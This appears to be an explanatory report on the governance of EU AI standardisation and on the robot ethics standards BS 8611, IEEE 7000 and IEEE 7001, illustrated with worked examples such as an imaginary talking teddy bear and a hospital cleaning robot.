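Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, had already criticised JTC 21's membership. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of the group's findings, reports that of the 143 members the group counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 23 (16%) came from academia, and 13 (9%) represented civil society.

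JTC 21 did its own count by questionnaire in the spring of 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, by this count, civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts appear to conflict, but much of the difference may come from how they classify consultants. The campaigners grouped consultancies with companies, while a consultant answering the questionnaire may well tick "independent" even if most of her income comes from a technology firm. The questionnaire also covers only the experts who answered it. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients, which would help a great deal in settling the question.

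CEN and CENELEC keep the membership list and minutes on a private platform, so outsiders can't check them. The list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication, and that anyone interested could ask to join through a national body. When the campaigners formally requested agendas, minutes and affiliations, the Commission answered that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing affiliations. The word "directly" matters because five officials from the department's AI Act unit had access to the committee's folders.

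The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know how AI systems work, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. Both points are true, but the people a standard is meant to protect, such as job applicants whom a biased system might reject, are mostly not its users.

Some of the groups with few members hold important positions, which headcounts don't show. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. But none of these organisations votes on the final text, because only the national bodies do.

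### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with public affiliations and minutes and a better balance of interests. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the AI standards would involve broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that the Commission must monitor that work in detail.

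In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor but rejected the expert-group rules. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission argued would shut out every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against that requirement, but not against having people say whom they work for, since a company's engineer can disclose her employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

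In a brief statement, CEN and CENELEC cited their internal rule that working documents should not leave the cooperating bodies, and said outsiders can see a draft at the public enquiry stage. They added that they had done more than was customary to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but newsletter readers still can't find out which company proposed a change.

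The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not satisfied on this point. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she praised the Commission's cooperation but asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to include more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.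 Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission broke no rule of good administration, but the campaigners have an official statement that the process should be more open. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which maintains that CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, can decide their own internal procedures.

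### Paying to take part and paying to read

Taking part mainly requires time. A large company can assign an engineer to a committee for five years, whereas a small charity would have to commit a good part of its staff. The EU tries to compensate with grants. The Commission says it gives on average €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation to cover their operations, and that Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million for specific activities. These sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, but it acknowledges that the length of the process, the expense and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back.

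Taking part in IEEE's process is cheaper for individuals, who can usually join a working group without paying for membership. But to vote in the ballot, they must belong to IEEE's Standards Association or pay a fee.

ISO, IEC and the national bodies also charge for the finished standards, and a single document commonly costs a hundred pounds or more. The sales help fund the system, which partly explains the secrecy about drafts. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. IEEE sells most of its standards too, but it offers IEEE 7001 as a free download under its GET programme, so anyone can check a company's claim to comply with it against the text.

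On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission had to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. Harmonised standards are those that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission had refused to release them, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in access to the law overrides those commercial interests.

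The scope of the ruling is disputed. The Commission argues that it doesn't cover drafts, minutes or membership lists, because a draft has no legal effect until the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal. Anjinho replied that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. The Commission seems to have the stronger legal argument about the drafts themselves, since the Court's reasoning depended on legal effect. But once a standard has legal effect, it is too late for readers to influence it.

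The ruling doesn't apply to standards that are not harmonised. BS 8611 supports no EU law, so a care home manager who wants to know which ethical hazards a robot's maker should have considered has to buy the standard or find a library that holds it.

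## How are a robot's ethical risks found before it is built?

BS 8611 includes a table of ethical hazards with advice on reducing each one. Designers can work through it much as they already check a machine for sharp edges and hot surfaces. A company that follows IEEE 7000 instead asks the people a product will affect what they care about, and turns their answers into engineering requirements. The two methods find different problems and could lead to different robot designs.

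### What counts as an ethical hazard

BS 8611 borrows its terms from safety engineering and widens their meaning. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being (quoted in Winfield and Winkle, 2020, *RoboTed*). An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

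A robot that might topple onto its owner is both a safety hazard and an ethical one, because physical hazards imply ethical hazards (BSI, 2023). BS 8611 also covers, under addiction, a robot that would pass a safety inspection but whose owner enjoys its company so much that she stops phoning her sister.

The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were a person), loss of trust, deception, infringements of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. At the launch, BSI's head of manufacturing also named dehumanisation and over-dependence on robots, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. A designer may be able to make a robot less deceptive by changing its voice or face, but can do little about unemployment except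 decide not to build the robot.

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on a trade website, reproduces one row of a four-page table of hazards. The hazard is a robot that trusts a human when it shouldn't. The risk is "malign or inadequate human control", and the suggested mitigation is a model of appropriate human control. According to a comment, the robot should also be able to reach a safe state in any other task it is doing. The suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance. The designers of a hospital delivery robot, for example, would still have to decide whose orders it should accept and what it should do with a tray of medicines while it refuses an order.

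### Rating, reducing and checking the risks

Designers then analyse each risk in words, numbers or both. One benchmark in BS 8611 is that, as a general principle, a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This is helpful for a robot that lifts patients, because designers can compare it with a nurse, but less helpful for a toy that sends children's voices to a distant server, because there is no human operator to compare it with.

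Each risk should be made "as low as reasonably practicable", a term from British safety law meaning that a designer can stop when the burden of reducing the risk further would far outweigh the benefit. Designers should look first for an inherently ethical design and use safeguards where that isn't practicable. For a toy, this could mean leaving out the camera so that it can't film anyone, or using encryption if it has one. The standard treats manuals and warnings separately and notes that some people near a robot won't be able to read a manual or understand an alarm. It also covers harm that people only perceive, because a harmless robot can still frighten someone.

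BS 8611 suggests six ways to check the result. Designers can try the robot out with users, verify its software, consult experts, assess its economic and social effects, review its legal position, and run compliance tests. Verification checks whether the designers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system. The standard acknowledges that verification requires a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to get, and that validation may give different results with different users. For example, one widower might find a companion robot comforting while another finds it insulting.

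Ethical risks are harder to predict in robots that learn, because two identical machines can behave differently after a year in different homes. Designers and operators should have a way to identify such changes in each robot. The standard also mentions a separate "ethical verification system" that would monitor the robot's actions while it runs. A robot could have several of these systems, such as one for privacy and another for environmental effects, but someone would have to decide what happens when they conflict.

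The foreword to the 2016 edition rules out claims of compliance and states that the edition doesn't cover autonomous systems without a body.

The 2023 revision updated the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. BSI's proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, explains that new types of robots had brought new ethical hazards since 2016. It also warns that the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every scenario. This matters because a designer under pressure may copy the mitigation from the table and consider the hazard dealt with.

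### RoboTED, a talking teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear called RoboTED. It was inspired by a character in Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but its abilities are closer to those of real robots. It recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs and tickles, sings, and tells stories that the child can interrupt with questions. It can shuffle and crawl on motorised limbs. Its eyes are cameras, and it uses the home's wifi to reach speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud. Parents can also use it as a child minder, listening, watching and speaking through the bear from elsewhere.

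Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards. Three were environmental: unsustainable materials, parts that nobody can repair, and parts that nobody can recycle. The table gives the other ten.

| Group | Hazard | What might happen | Risk | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | Audible crawling sound |
| Physical | Battery overheating | The battery or charger catches fire | Medium | Lower-risk rechargeable batteries |
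| Psychological | Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep" function |
| Psychological | Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | No language that suggests feelings |
| Psychological | Over-trusting by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Notice when child minder mode starts; parents speak in their own voices |
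| Psychological | Over-trusting by parents | They come to rely on the child minder function | High | Remove the function |
| Psychological | Uncanny valley | The bear seems almost alive and frightens the child | Low | Cartoon voice; early trials with children |
| Privacy and security | Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
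| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data, open to audit |
| Privacy and security | Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out why an accident happened | High | Secure data logger inside the bear |

The most drastic change is to remove the child minder function, because Winfield and Winkle judged the risk of parents relying on it too great for any safeguard. Yet they also propose announcing when the bear is in this mode. Otherwise, a child might tell the bear a secret without knowing that her parents are listening. She might also tell it something she is too embarrassed to say to them directly, hoping they will hear, when they aren't listening. The announcement is unnecessary if the designer removes the function.

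Most of the other changes are less burdensome. The sleep function is a new feature that came directly from thinking about addiction. The rule on feelings would stop the bear from saying "I like you" or asking "Why are you sad?" It is easier to enforce when designers choose a chatbot's phrases than when a large language model produces them.

The assessment has some weaknesses. BS 8611 suggests a check for each mitigation, but Winfield and Winkle include no column for checks in their tables. They describe their ratings as the likelihood of each risk, although the standard's definition of risk also includes severity. A burning battery is much worse than a stumble, but both are rated "medium". Likelihood makes no sense for the missing data log, because investigators certainly won't have a log until someone fits a logger.

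Two of the changes also conflict. Deleting personal data immediately protects the child's privacy, but a logger keeps a record of what the bear did and how it responded. Winfield and Winkle limit the problem by storing only the last few hours, inside the bear, but a record of the bear's replies would still reveal a lot about what the child had said. Such conflicts can be easy to miss when assessing hazards one at a time.

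### Hazards that are not on the list

Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective and say that it works only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. BS 8611 had not listed five of the hazards they identified: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. They also say that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as over-trusting, and that designers should consult a wide range of users and get help from psychologists or social scientists.

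In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Purrble, a plush toy that was already on sale and is meant to help children calm down. It has a vibrating heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it. Its program is little more than a counter, which goes up a point when someone touches the toy's back and down 20 when they turn it upside down. Purrble has no network connection and collects no data, so the team found no privacy or security risks.

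The psychological risks were harder to spot. A child who depends on Purrble, a toy meant to relieve anxiety, may become anxious when the batteries die or her brother has it. Other children might see Purrble as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. These risks come from how people behave around the toy, and the team thought designers would not easily find them with BS 8611 alone. The team relied on its 11 authors' experience in fields from AI to psychology, which a small toy company would find hard to match.

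In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) tried to make this kind of search more systematic by adapting HAZOP, a safety method in which a group applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite" to each function of a system. They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot that in their scenario offers to set up a video call when it detects that its user may be lonely. When they applied "more" to this function, they imagined a user who is told she seems lonely so often that she begins to doubt her own feelings.

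They recorded 21 hazards, counting some types more than once. The two missing from the 2023 edition of BS 8611 were this "erosion of confidence" and a change in what users associate with socialising, since the robot offers company as a remedy for a bad mood. The exercise shows that guide words can lead a group to hazards outside the standard's list. But the only participants were the paper's five authors, and they had no comparison group working without the guide words, so the study can't show how much the words helped.

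### How IEEE 7000 turns values into requirements

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, divides the work into five processes. The first produces a concept of operations, a broad statement of what the organisation wants the system to do and how it assumes the system will be used. The team also examines where people will use the system, whom it will affect, and whether it is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. This stage works best for a product with a known setting, such as a care robot for a nursing home, and is less useful for a general-purpose camera or chip, whose makers can't know where it will be used.

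In the second process, the team asks stakeholders what they value. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, set out three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the team asks which human, social, economic or other values the system would help or harm if people used it on a large scale.
- Virtue ethics is concerned with character, so the team asks how large-scale use of the system would affect the character of the people involved in the long run.
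- Duty ethics is concerned with principles that people ought to keep, so the team asks which personal maxims or value priorities are at stake that its members would want society to preserve.

A team can add a question from the local culture's philosophical or spiritual tradition. The team does not have to choose one of these theories over the rest, because each can help it notice things it might miss with the others. Someone thinking only about consequences might welcome a robot that settles every quarrel between two children, while someone thinking about character would wonder whether the children would ever learn to make up by themselves.

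In three case studies, participants answering these questions each named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, management students listed 54 ways the platform might harm a value and 63 values it might promote. These counts reflect what people could imagine and don't measure how many of the harms would occur.

The team then groups the answers around core values, which people mostly want for their own sake. Under each core value, the team lists its value qualities, the particular ways the product could realise or undermine it. Because stakeholders rarely mention everything that matters, the team uses the law and the philosophical literature to complete each group. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, whether it uses people merely as a means, and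 whether the leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking by their own principles. They also consider the environment and existing ethical guidelines.

The third process turns each combination of core value and value quality into an ethical value requirement. For privacy and informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that users should be able to consent easily, with information they can access immediately and a layperson can understand. Some requirements concern the organisation. For example, a shop whose app lets customers call for help must employ enough staff to answer.

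In the fourth process, engineers identify threats, which are things that could prevent the system from meeting its requirements. They design a control against each threat, usually a system requirement. For high-risk systems, they also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and record the risk that remains.

The fifth process, transparency management, deals with communication and records. A document called the Value Register links each core value by number to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. Years later, an engineer who wonders why a product has an expensive part can trace that part back to the value it protects.

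The standard also defines the role of a Value Lead, who guides the team through the process and needs to know both moral philosophy and how engineers develop systems. Managers, engineers and product managers all share the work, so the Value Lead is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics". Senior managers have to commit time and money and accept responsibility for the priorities.

### A child's privacy, from value to circuit

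The following example also uses RoboTED to show how the steps of IEEE 7000 fit together. It is invented and is not part of Winfield and Winkle's assessment.

The concept of operations describes a toy bear that a five-year-old keeps in her bedroom and takes to the kitchen when friends visit. The bear therefore affects those friends, whose parents never agreed to a camera, as well as the company that runs the cloud service. A parent asked about consequences worries that a million such bears would create a huge store of children's voices. A teacher asked about character wonders whether a child whose toy secretly reports to her parents would learn to confide in nobody. A designer asked about duty offers the maxim that one should not listen to people in secret.

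The team groups these answers under the child's privacy. One of its qualities is that she knows when somebody is listening, and data-protection law adds others, such as limits on how long the company may keep recordings. Suppose that the managers rank privacy first and parents' reassurance second, and decide to keep the child minder function. The register might then contain this chain:

| Step | Entry |
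|---|---|
| Core value 1 | The child's privacy |
| Value quality 1.2 | The child knows when a parent can hear or see her through the bear |
| Ethical value requirement 1.2.1 | A child of five can tell, without reading, whether a parent is connected; in trials, at least nine children in ten answer correctly |
| Threat 1.2.1a | A parent or a software fault turns off the signal while the microphone stays connected |
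| Control 1.2.1a | The circuit that connects the microphone to the parent's phone also powers a light on the bear's chest, and no software can separate them |
| Check | Engineers try to connect the microphone with the light off; researchers repeat the trial with children |

The result resembles Winfield and Winkle's notice about child minder mode, but is more demanding. A recorded announcement would meet the requirement in their table even if most children misunderstood it, whereas here the design could fail the trial. The register also guards against a later engineer removing the light to save a few pence.

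### What each method catches

The hazard table helps raise risks that nobody in the room would mention. Parents asked about a talking bear, for example, might well discuss privacy and bedtime but forget about landfill. The table also takes less work to use. A small team can assess a robot against it by itself, whereas IEEE 7000 calls for interviews, a trained Value Lead and the cooperation of suppliers. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that a company may have to drop suppliers that won't give access to their systems. However, IEEE 7000 is free, while the trade article gave the table's price in 2017 as £158 for non-members.

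IEEE 7000 is better at finding what matters in a particular place, including benefits, which a list of hazards leaves out. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that lists can even distort the search. They describe a fashion shop that planned to track older customers' locations indoors. Students who had read a list of values that included privacy identified privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, who had talked to customers in the shop instead of reading the list, found that helpfulness mattered most. The older customers were content to share their location if it brought an assistant quickly.

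This is weak evidence against lists. The second group hadn't read the list, but it had also visited the shop, and the conversations alone could explain the result. Spiekermann and Winkler also expect privacy to move back up at the ranking stage, which takes account of law and existing guidelines. Their method therefore still depends on lists, although it uses them later.

The methods can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Winfield and Winkle would remove the child minder function because of its possible effects on parents. Under IEEE 7000, parents are stakeholders, and if they say that the function lets them cook dinner without worrying, that becomes a benefit to weigh. Neither approach is obviously right, because a hazard assessment gives little weight to what people lose when a function is removed, and a consultation may give too much weight to the most confident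 speakers, who are unlikely to be young children.

Repeating the risk assessment during development helps. In their paper on IEEE 7001, Winfield and colleagues imagine a maker of hospital cleaning robots that visits hospitals, drafts transparency requirements and a product specification, and assesses the specification against BS 8611. It then revises the design and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks. Starting early also matters. Spiekermann and Winkler report that when a telemedicine company adopted their method after fixing its business purpose, its managers were less willing to change course.

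### Following the process to a bad result

One objection to IEEE 7000 is that a company can follow every step and still build something harmful. Suppose RoboTED's maker consults parents and toy shops, finds that they value companionship, and ranks it first. The company might then require the bear to keep a child engaged for at least two hours a day. Its register would meet the standard, even though the company had made addictive use a design goal instead of treating it as a hazard.

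IEEE 7000 does not prescribe what is ethical. It states that following it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result "depends on the moral capabilities and choices of those who use the standard". The company using the standard also selects the stakeholders, and its top managers evaluate how important each value is.

Defenders of the standard reply that no fixed set of values would be enough. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when told that a user was sad. Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to give a cuddle, while its counterpart from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had promised life would be fun. The first answer conveys compassion and the second toughness, and common lists of AI principles include neither. On this view, a standard can make developers notice that they are choosing values, make managers take responsibility,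 and leave a record that auditors or authorities can examine. The ranking criteria also offer some protection. A company that required two hours' play a day would have trouble claiming that it avoided unnecessary harm or did not use children merely as a means to sales.

Spiekermann and Winkler add that the method finds ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. They quote the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, who expected it to change 80–85% of how one designs a system and would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging, but it comes from the method's own developers. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), Spiekermann wrote the standard's first draft, starting from their own earlier textbook. Designers must also still act on the harms they find in order to prevent them.

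The reply counters the charge that the process is empty, since a company that honestly applied the criteria would probably reject the two-hour target. It is weaker when a company applies them carelessly or cynically, because the record deters such a company only if someone outside reads it. BS 8611 has a similar weakness, because a team can rate its own robot's risks as low. But an outsider who has the list of hazards can at least ask what the company did about addiction. A company that uses IEEE 7000 could give its critics the same advantage by checking its requirements against the BS 8611 table before engineers start building.

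## What does IEEE 7001 require for a system to count as transparent?

IEEE 7001 treats transparency separately for five groups of people, because a pensioner with a care robot and an engineer investigating the robot's crash need different information. A company has to decide how much each group should be able to find out about its robot's behaviour. The standard has a scale for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most a system can achieve), so a robot gets five scores and can do well on one and badly on another.

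### Looking for properties

No instrument can measure transparency, so the draft of IEEE 7001 defines each level as a property that an assessor can check for, as Winfield and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper. How well a user understands a robot depends a great deal on the documentation, and how much an investigator can learn about an accident depends on what the robot recorded. An assessor can check for both. Another such property is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" The assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has the property, so two assessors who test the same function will probably agree.

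The drafters settled on five levels as a compromise, since a finer scale would have made neighbouring levels hard to tell apart. They also chose levels that would stretch designers over levels that most well-designed systems could already reach. Level 1 generally describes something that good systems already had in 2021 or could easily add, but some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research.

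The published standard, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), keeps this approach. It sets requirements for each level but doesn't advise designers on how to meet them. It covers the engineering process as well as the product, and it applies to systems that use machine learning and to their training data. It doesn't cover what machines disclose to each other, such as the messages two delivery robots exchange to coordinate their use of a lift.

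IEEE calls 7001 an "umbrella" standard, from which standards for specific fields such as driverless cars or healthcare might develop. Winfield and colleagues thought such standards would be one sign of success, but IEEE lists none from the working group that wrote 7001.

### What users can ask for

IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the published standard's five groups as users, the broader public, people who validate or certify systems, investigators, and expert advisers in litigation or administrative proceedings. The draft called the last group lawyers and expert witnesses.

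Winfield and colleagues printed a shortened form of the draft's levels for users, for robots only. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) summarised the published version of these levels, which applies to all autonomous systems, in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*.

| Level | Draft, abridged, for robots (Winfield and colleagues) | Published standard (summary by Winikoff and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
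| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | General information on how the system works and, if relevant, on the data it uses |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action in speech or text | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
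| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

For some users, level 4 may matter more than level 3. A man who lives alone could ask his care robot what it would do if he fell, and learn before any emergency whether it would call for help. Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021, although they note that SHRDLU, a language program, had answered "why" questions in 1972. A robot that runs on a language model can now answer both "why" and "what if" questions fluently, but its answers may not be true.

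The published standard fills the gap at level 5 by requiring a robot to adapt its explanations to what a particular user needs. This doesn't suit a yes-or-no test very well because the assessor has to use judgement, whereas it is easy to establish that a robot explains itself continuously.

The user levels in the draft are not cumulative. A designer may provide the interactive simulation instead of the manual, or both. A robot described only as "level 4 for users" might therefore answer hypothetical questions but have no manual, so an accurate description has to list every level the robot meets.

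### What investigators get

For investigators, each level includes everything in the levels below it. The wording here comes from the 2021 paper and is again an abridged version for robots. Winikoff and colleagues confirm that the published standard also requires an event data recorder for this group.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide (draft, abridged) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
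| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (the signals that drive the robot's moving parts) |
| 3 | A log that also records high-level decisions and conforms to an existing open or industry standard |
| 4 | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
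| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 3 requires conformity to a logging standard, which was awkward in 2021 because the car industry had one but robots in general did not. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of an open standard for social robots, with an optional field for a decision and its reason. If a manufacturer logged every decision and reason in its own format and supplied an excellent viewer, its robot would still stay at level 2, because the levels are cumulative. The condition has a good purpose, since a shared format would let investigators read logs from many makers, but it makes a robot's score depend partly on whether somebody else has written a standard.

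Level 4 is hard for a different reason. Logging why a robot decided something requires access to the inner workings of its control system, which the programming interface doesn't normally provide. A company that builds its product on another firm's robot might be unable to get that access at any price. Level 5 adds only some display software, so moving from level 3 to level 4 is much harder than moving from level 4 to level 5.

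### The public, certifiers and lawyers

Winfield and colleagues describe only some of the levels for the other three groups, partly through worked examples. The table combines these descriptions and examples, which all come from the draft.

| Level | Public and bystanders | Safety certifiers | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is unlikely to pass for anything but a machine, and identifies itself | Documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, with a technical specification | Certified quality management |
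| 2 | Visible cues to where the sensors are; public information on what data the system stores and why | Descriptions of the system and its validation, alongside safety certification | An ethical risk assessment, for instance under BS 8611 |
| 3 | – | A high-level model or simulation of the system | Processes of ethical governance in the company |
| 4 | – | – | Complete audit trails for all of these |

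At higher levels, certifiers may also need the source code and everything required to repeat the maker's tests. If the system learns, that includes details of its training data's source and contents. Winikoff and colleagues report that the published standard still contains requirements to warn bystanders about data collection and to tell certifiers about verification and validation.

The levels for lawyers are more about the manufacturer's conduct than the robot's. They would help a court decide whether the manufacturer had taken care, but lawyers who want to find out what the robot did have to use the information that investigators, certifiers and users receive. Level 2 requires only that somebody carried out a risk assessment and that lawyers can see it, so a robot could reach that level even if the assessment found many high risks.

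Transparency for the public is the hardest kind to build into a product, because it depends partly on the quality of journalism, which a manufacturer can do little about. Winfield and colleagues want everyone to understand roughly how robots work, so that people can share streets with them and argue sensibly about which ones to allow. They suggest documentaries, science cafés and journalism without hype.

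### Why a claim of compliance says so little

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances is enough, and Winfield and colleagues expected practically all robots to come with one. Almost every manufacturer could therefore claim compliance, even if its robot keeps no records and films people without warning them.

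Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare statement of compliance "would be misleading" and want the full set of levels instead.

A low threshold makes sense for a standard with such a wide scope. Any minimum strict enough for a car's autopilot, which can kill, would be absurd for a music recommender, which harms nobody when it picks a bad song. The drafters therefore left the adequate level of transparency to an ethical risk assessment, based on how much harm could follow if the system failed or somebody tampered with it. The drawback is that two makers of the same kind of care robot can offer very different levels of transparency and both comply. A hospital that wants decisions logged has to specify "investigators, level 3" in the contract, because "IEEE 7001 compliant" doesn't guarantee logging.

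### Assessing the teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues describe two uses of the standard. A System Transparency Assessment records which levels an existing system meets, and a System Transparency Specification sets the levels that a planned system should meet.

They demonstrate the first on RoboTED, the imaginary talking bear whose hazards Winfield and Winkle had already assessed. They assume its maker has since added the data logger recommended in that assessment.

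| Group | Levels met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, covering risks such as addiction, protection against hackers and how to check that the bear has deleted personal data; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes from sleep |
| Certifiers | 2 | Safety certification under the European standard for electric toys; descriptions of the bear and its validation |
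| Investigators | 2 | The data logger |
| Lawyers | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, available on request |

The levels the bear doesn't meet are the most useful part. It doesn't meet level 3 for users, so a child who wants to know why it crawled away might not get an explanation. It also doesn't meet level 2 for the public, so a visiting friend might not be told that its eyes are cameras. An investigator could use the logger to see that the bear crawled towards the stairs after a particular command, but not what decision led to the movement.

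RoboTED's Level 1 score for the public seems generous. That level requires a system to follow the Turing Red Flag rule at the start of every interaction, but RoboTED announces itself only when it powers up or wakes, so a friend who arrives ten minutes later hears no announcement. Most children would recognise a talking teddy bear as a toy, but the missing announcement would matter more with a lifelike android at a reception desk, which might wake once in the morning and then meet a hundred people.

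A parent can't learn from the assessment whether these levels are good enough for a small child's toy. To judge that, someone has to compare them with the toy's hazards. One of those hazards was deception, and a bear that can't explain its behaviour does little to correct a child who thinks it has feelings.

### Specifying a hospital cleaning robot

The second example returns to the imaginary maker of hospital cleaning robots, a company Winfield and colleagues call nextVac. It chooses a transparency level for each group before designing the product.

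| Group | Levels chosen | What nextVac will provide | Reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, written to an international standard for such documents; an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers | The robot has few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate, and needs no complex interface |
| Public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design; lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing; cues to its sensors; public information on stored data | None given |
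| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification; descriptions of the robot and its validation; a simulation | None given |
| Investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data | The robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn |
| Lawyers | 4 | Certified quality management, a BS 8611 assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails | None given |

The highest level, the one for lawyers, probably takes the least work to meet. nextVac already has certified quality management, ethical governance and audit trails, so it only needs to add a risk assessment. Level 3 for certifiers takes more work, because engineers have to build a simulation of the robot.

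Winfield and colleagues think it is worth asking why higher levels are unnecessary, and they answer this for users and investigators. The argument about investigators is convincing. If the robot stops in front of a fire door, the log will show what it sensed and its decision to stop. The robot follows a fixed program with few behaviours, so an engineer can probably work out the reason from the program. This would be much harder if nextVac later added a navigation system that learns, and the company would then have to reconsider level 4.

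The argument about users is more debatable. A nurse who finds the robot blocking a doorway wants to know why, to decide whether to move a trolley or call an engineer. Two different warning lights might indicate the cause faster than a conversation would, but they work only for causes that nextVac has anticipated.

The plan also contains a conflict that Winfield and colleagues don't mention. Level 3 for investigators includes level 1, which requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and in a hospital corridor these are largely patients and staff. But nextVac has promised to log no personal data. It might be able to do both by using sensors that detect distances and shapes instead of cameras, but it has to decide this before it chooses the hardware. Finding such problems early is a good reason to write the specification first.

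### When transparency conflicts with other aims

The drafters had difficulty agreeing on whether a log is enough or people need an explanation. A log is hard to read, but an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. Suppose a care robot stops because it mistakes a man's legs for a chair. It says a chair was in the way when someone asks why it stopped. The explanation repeats the mistake, but a camera recording would reveal it.

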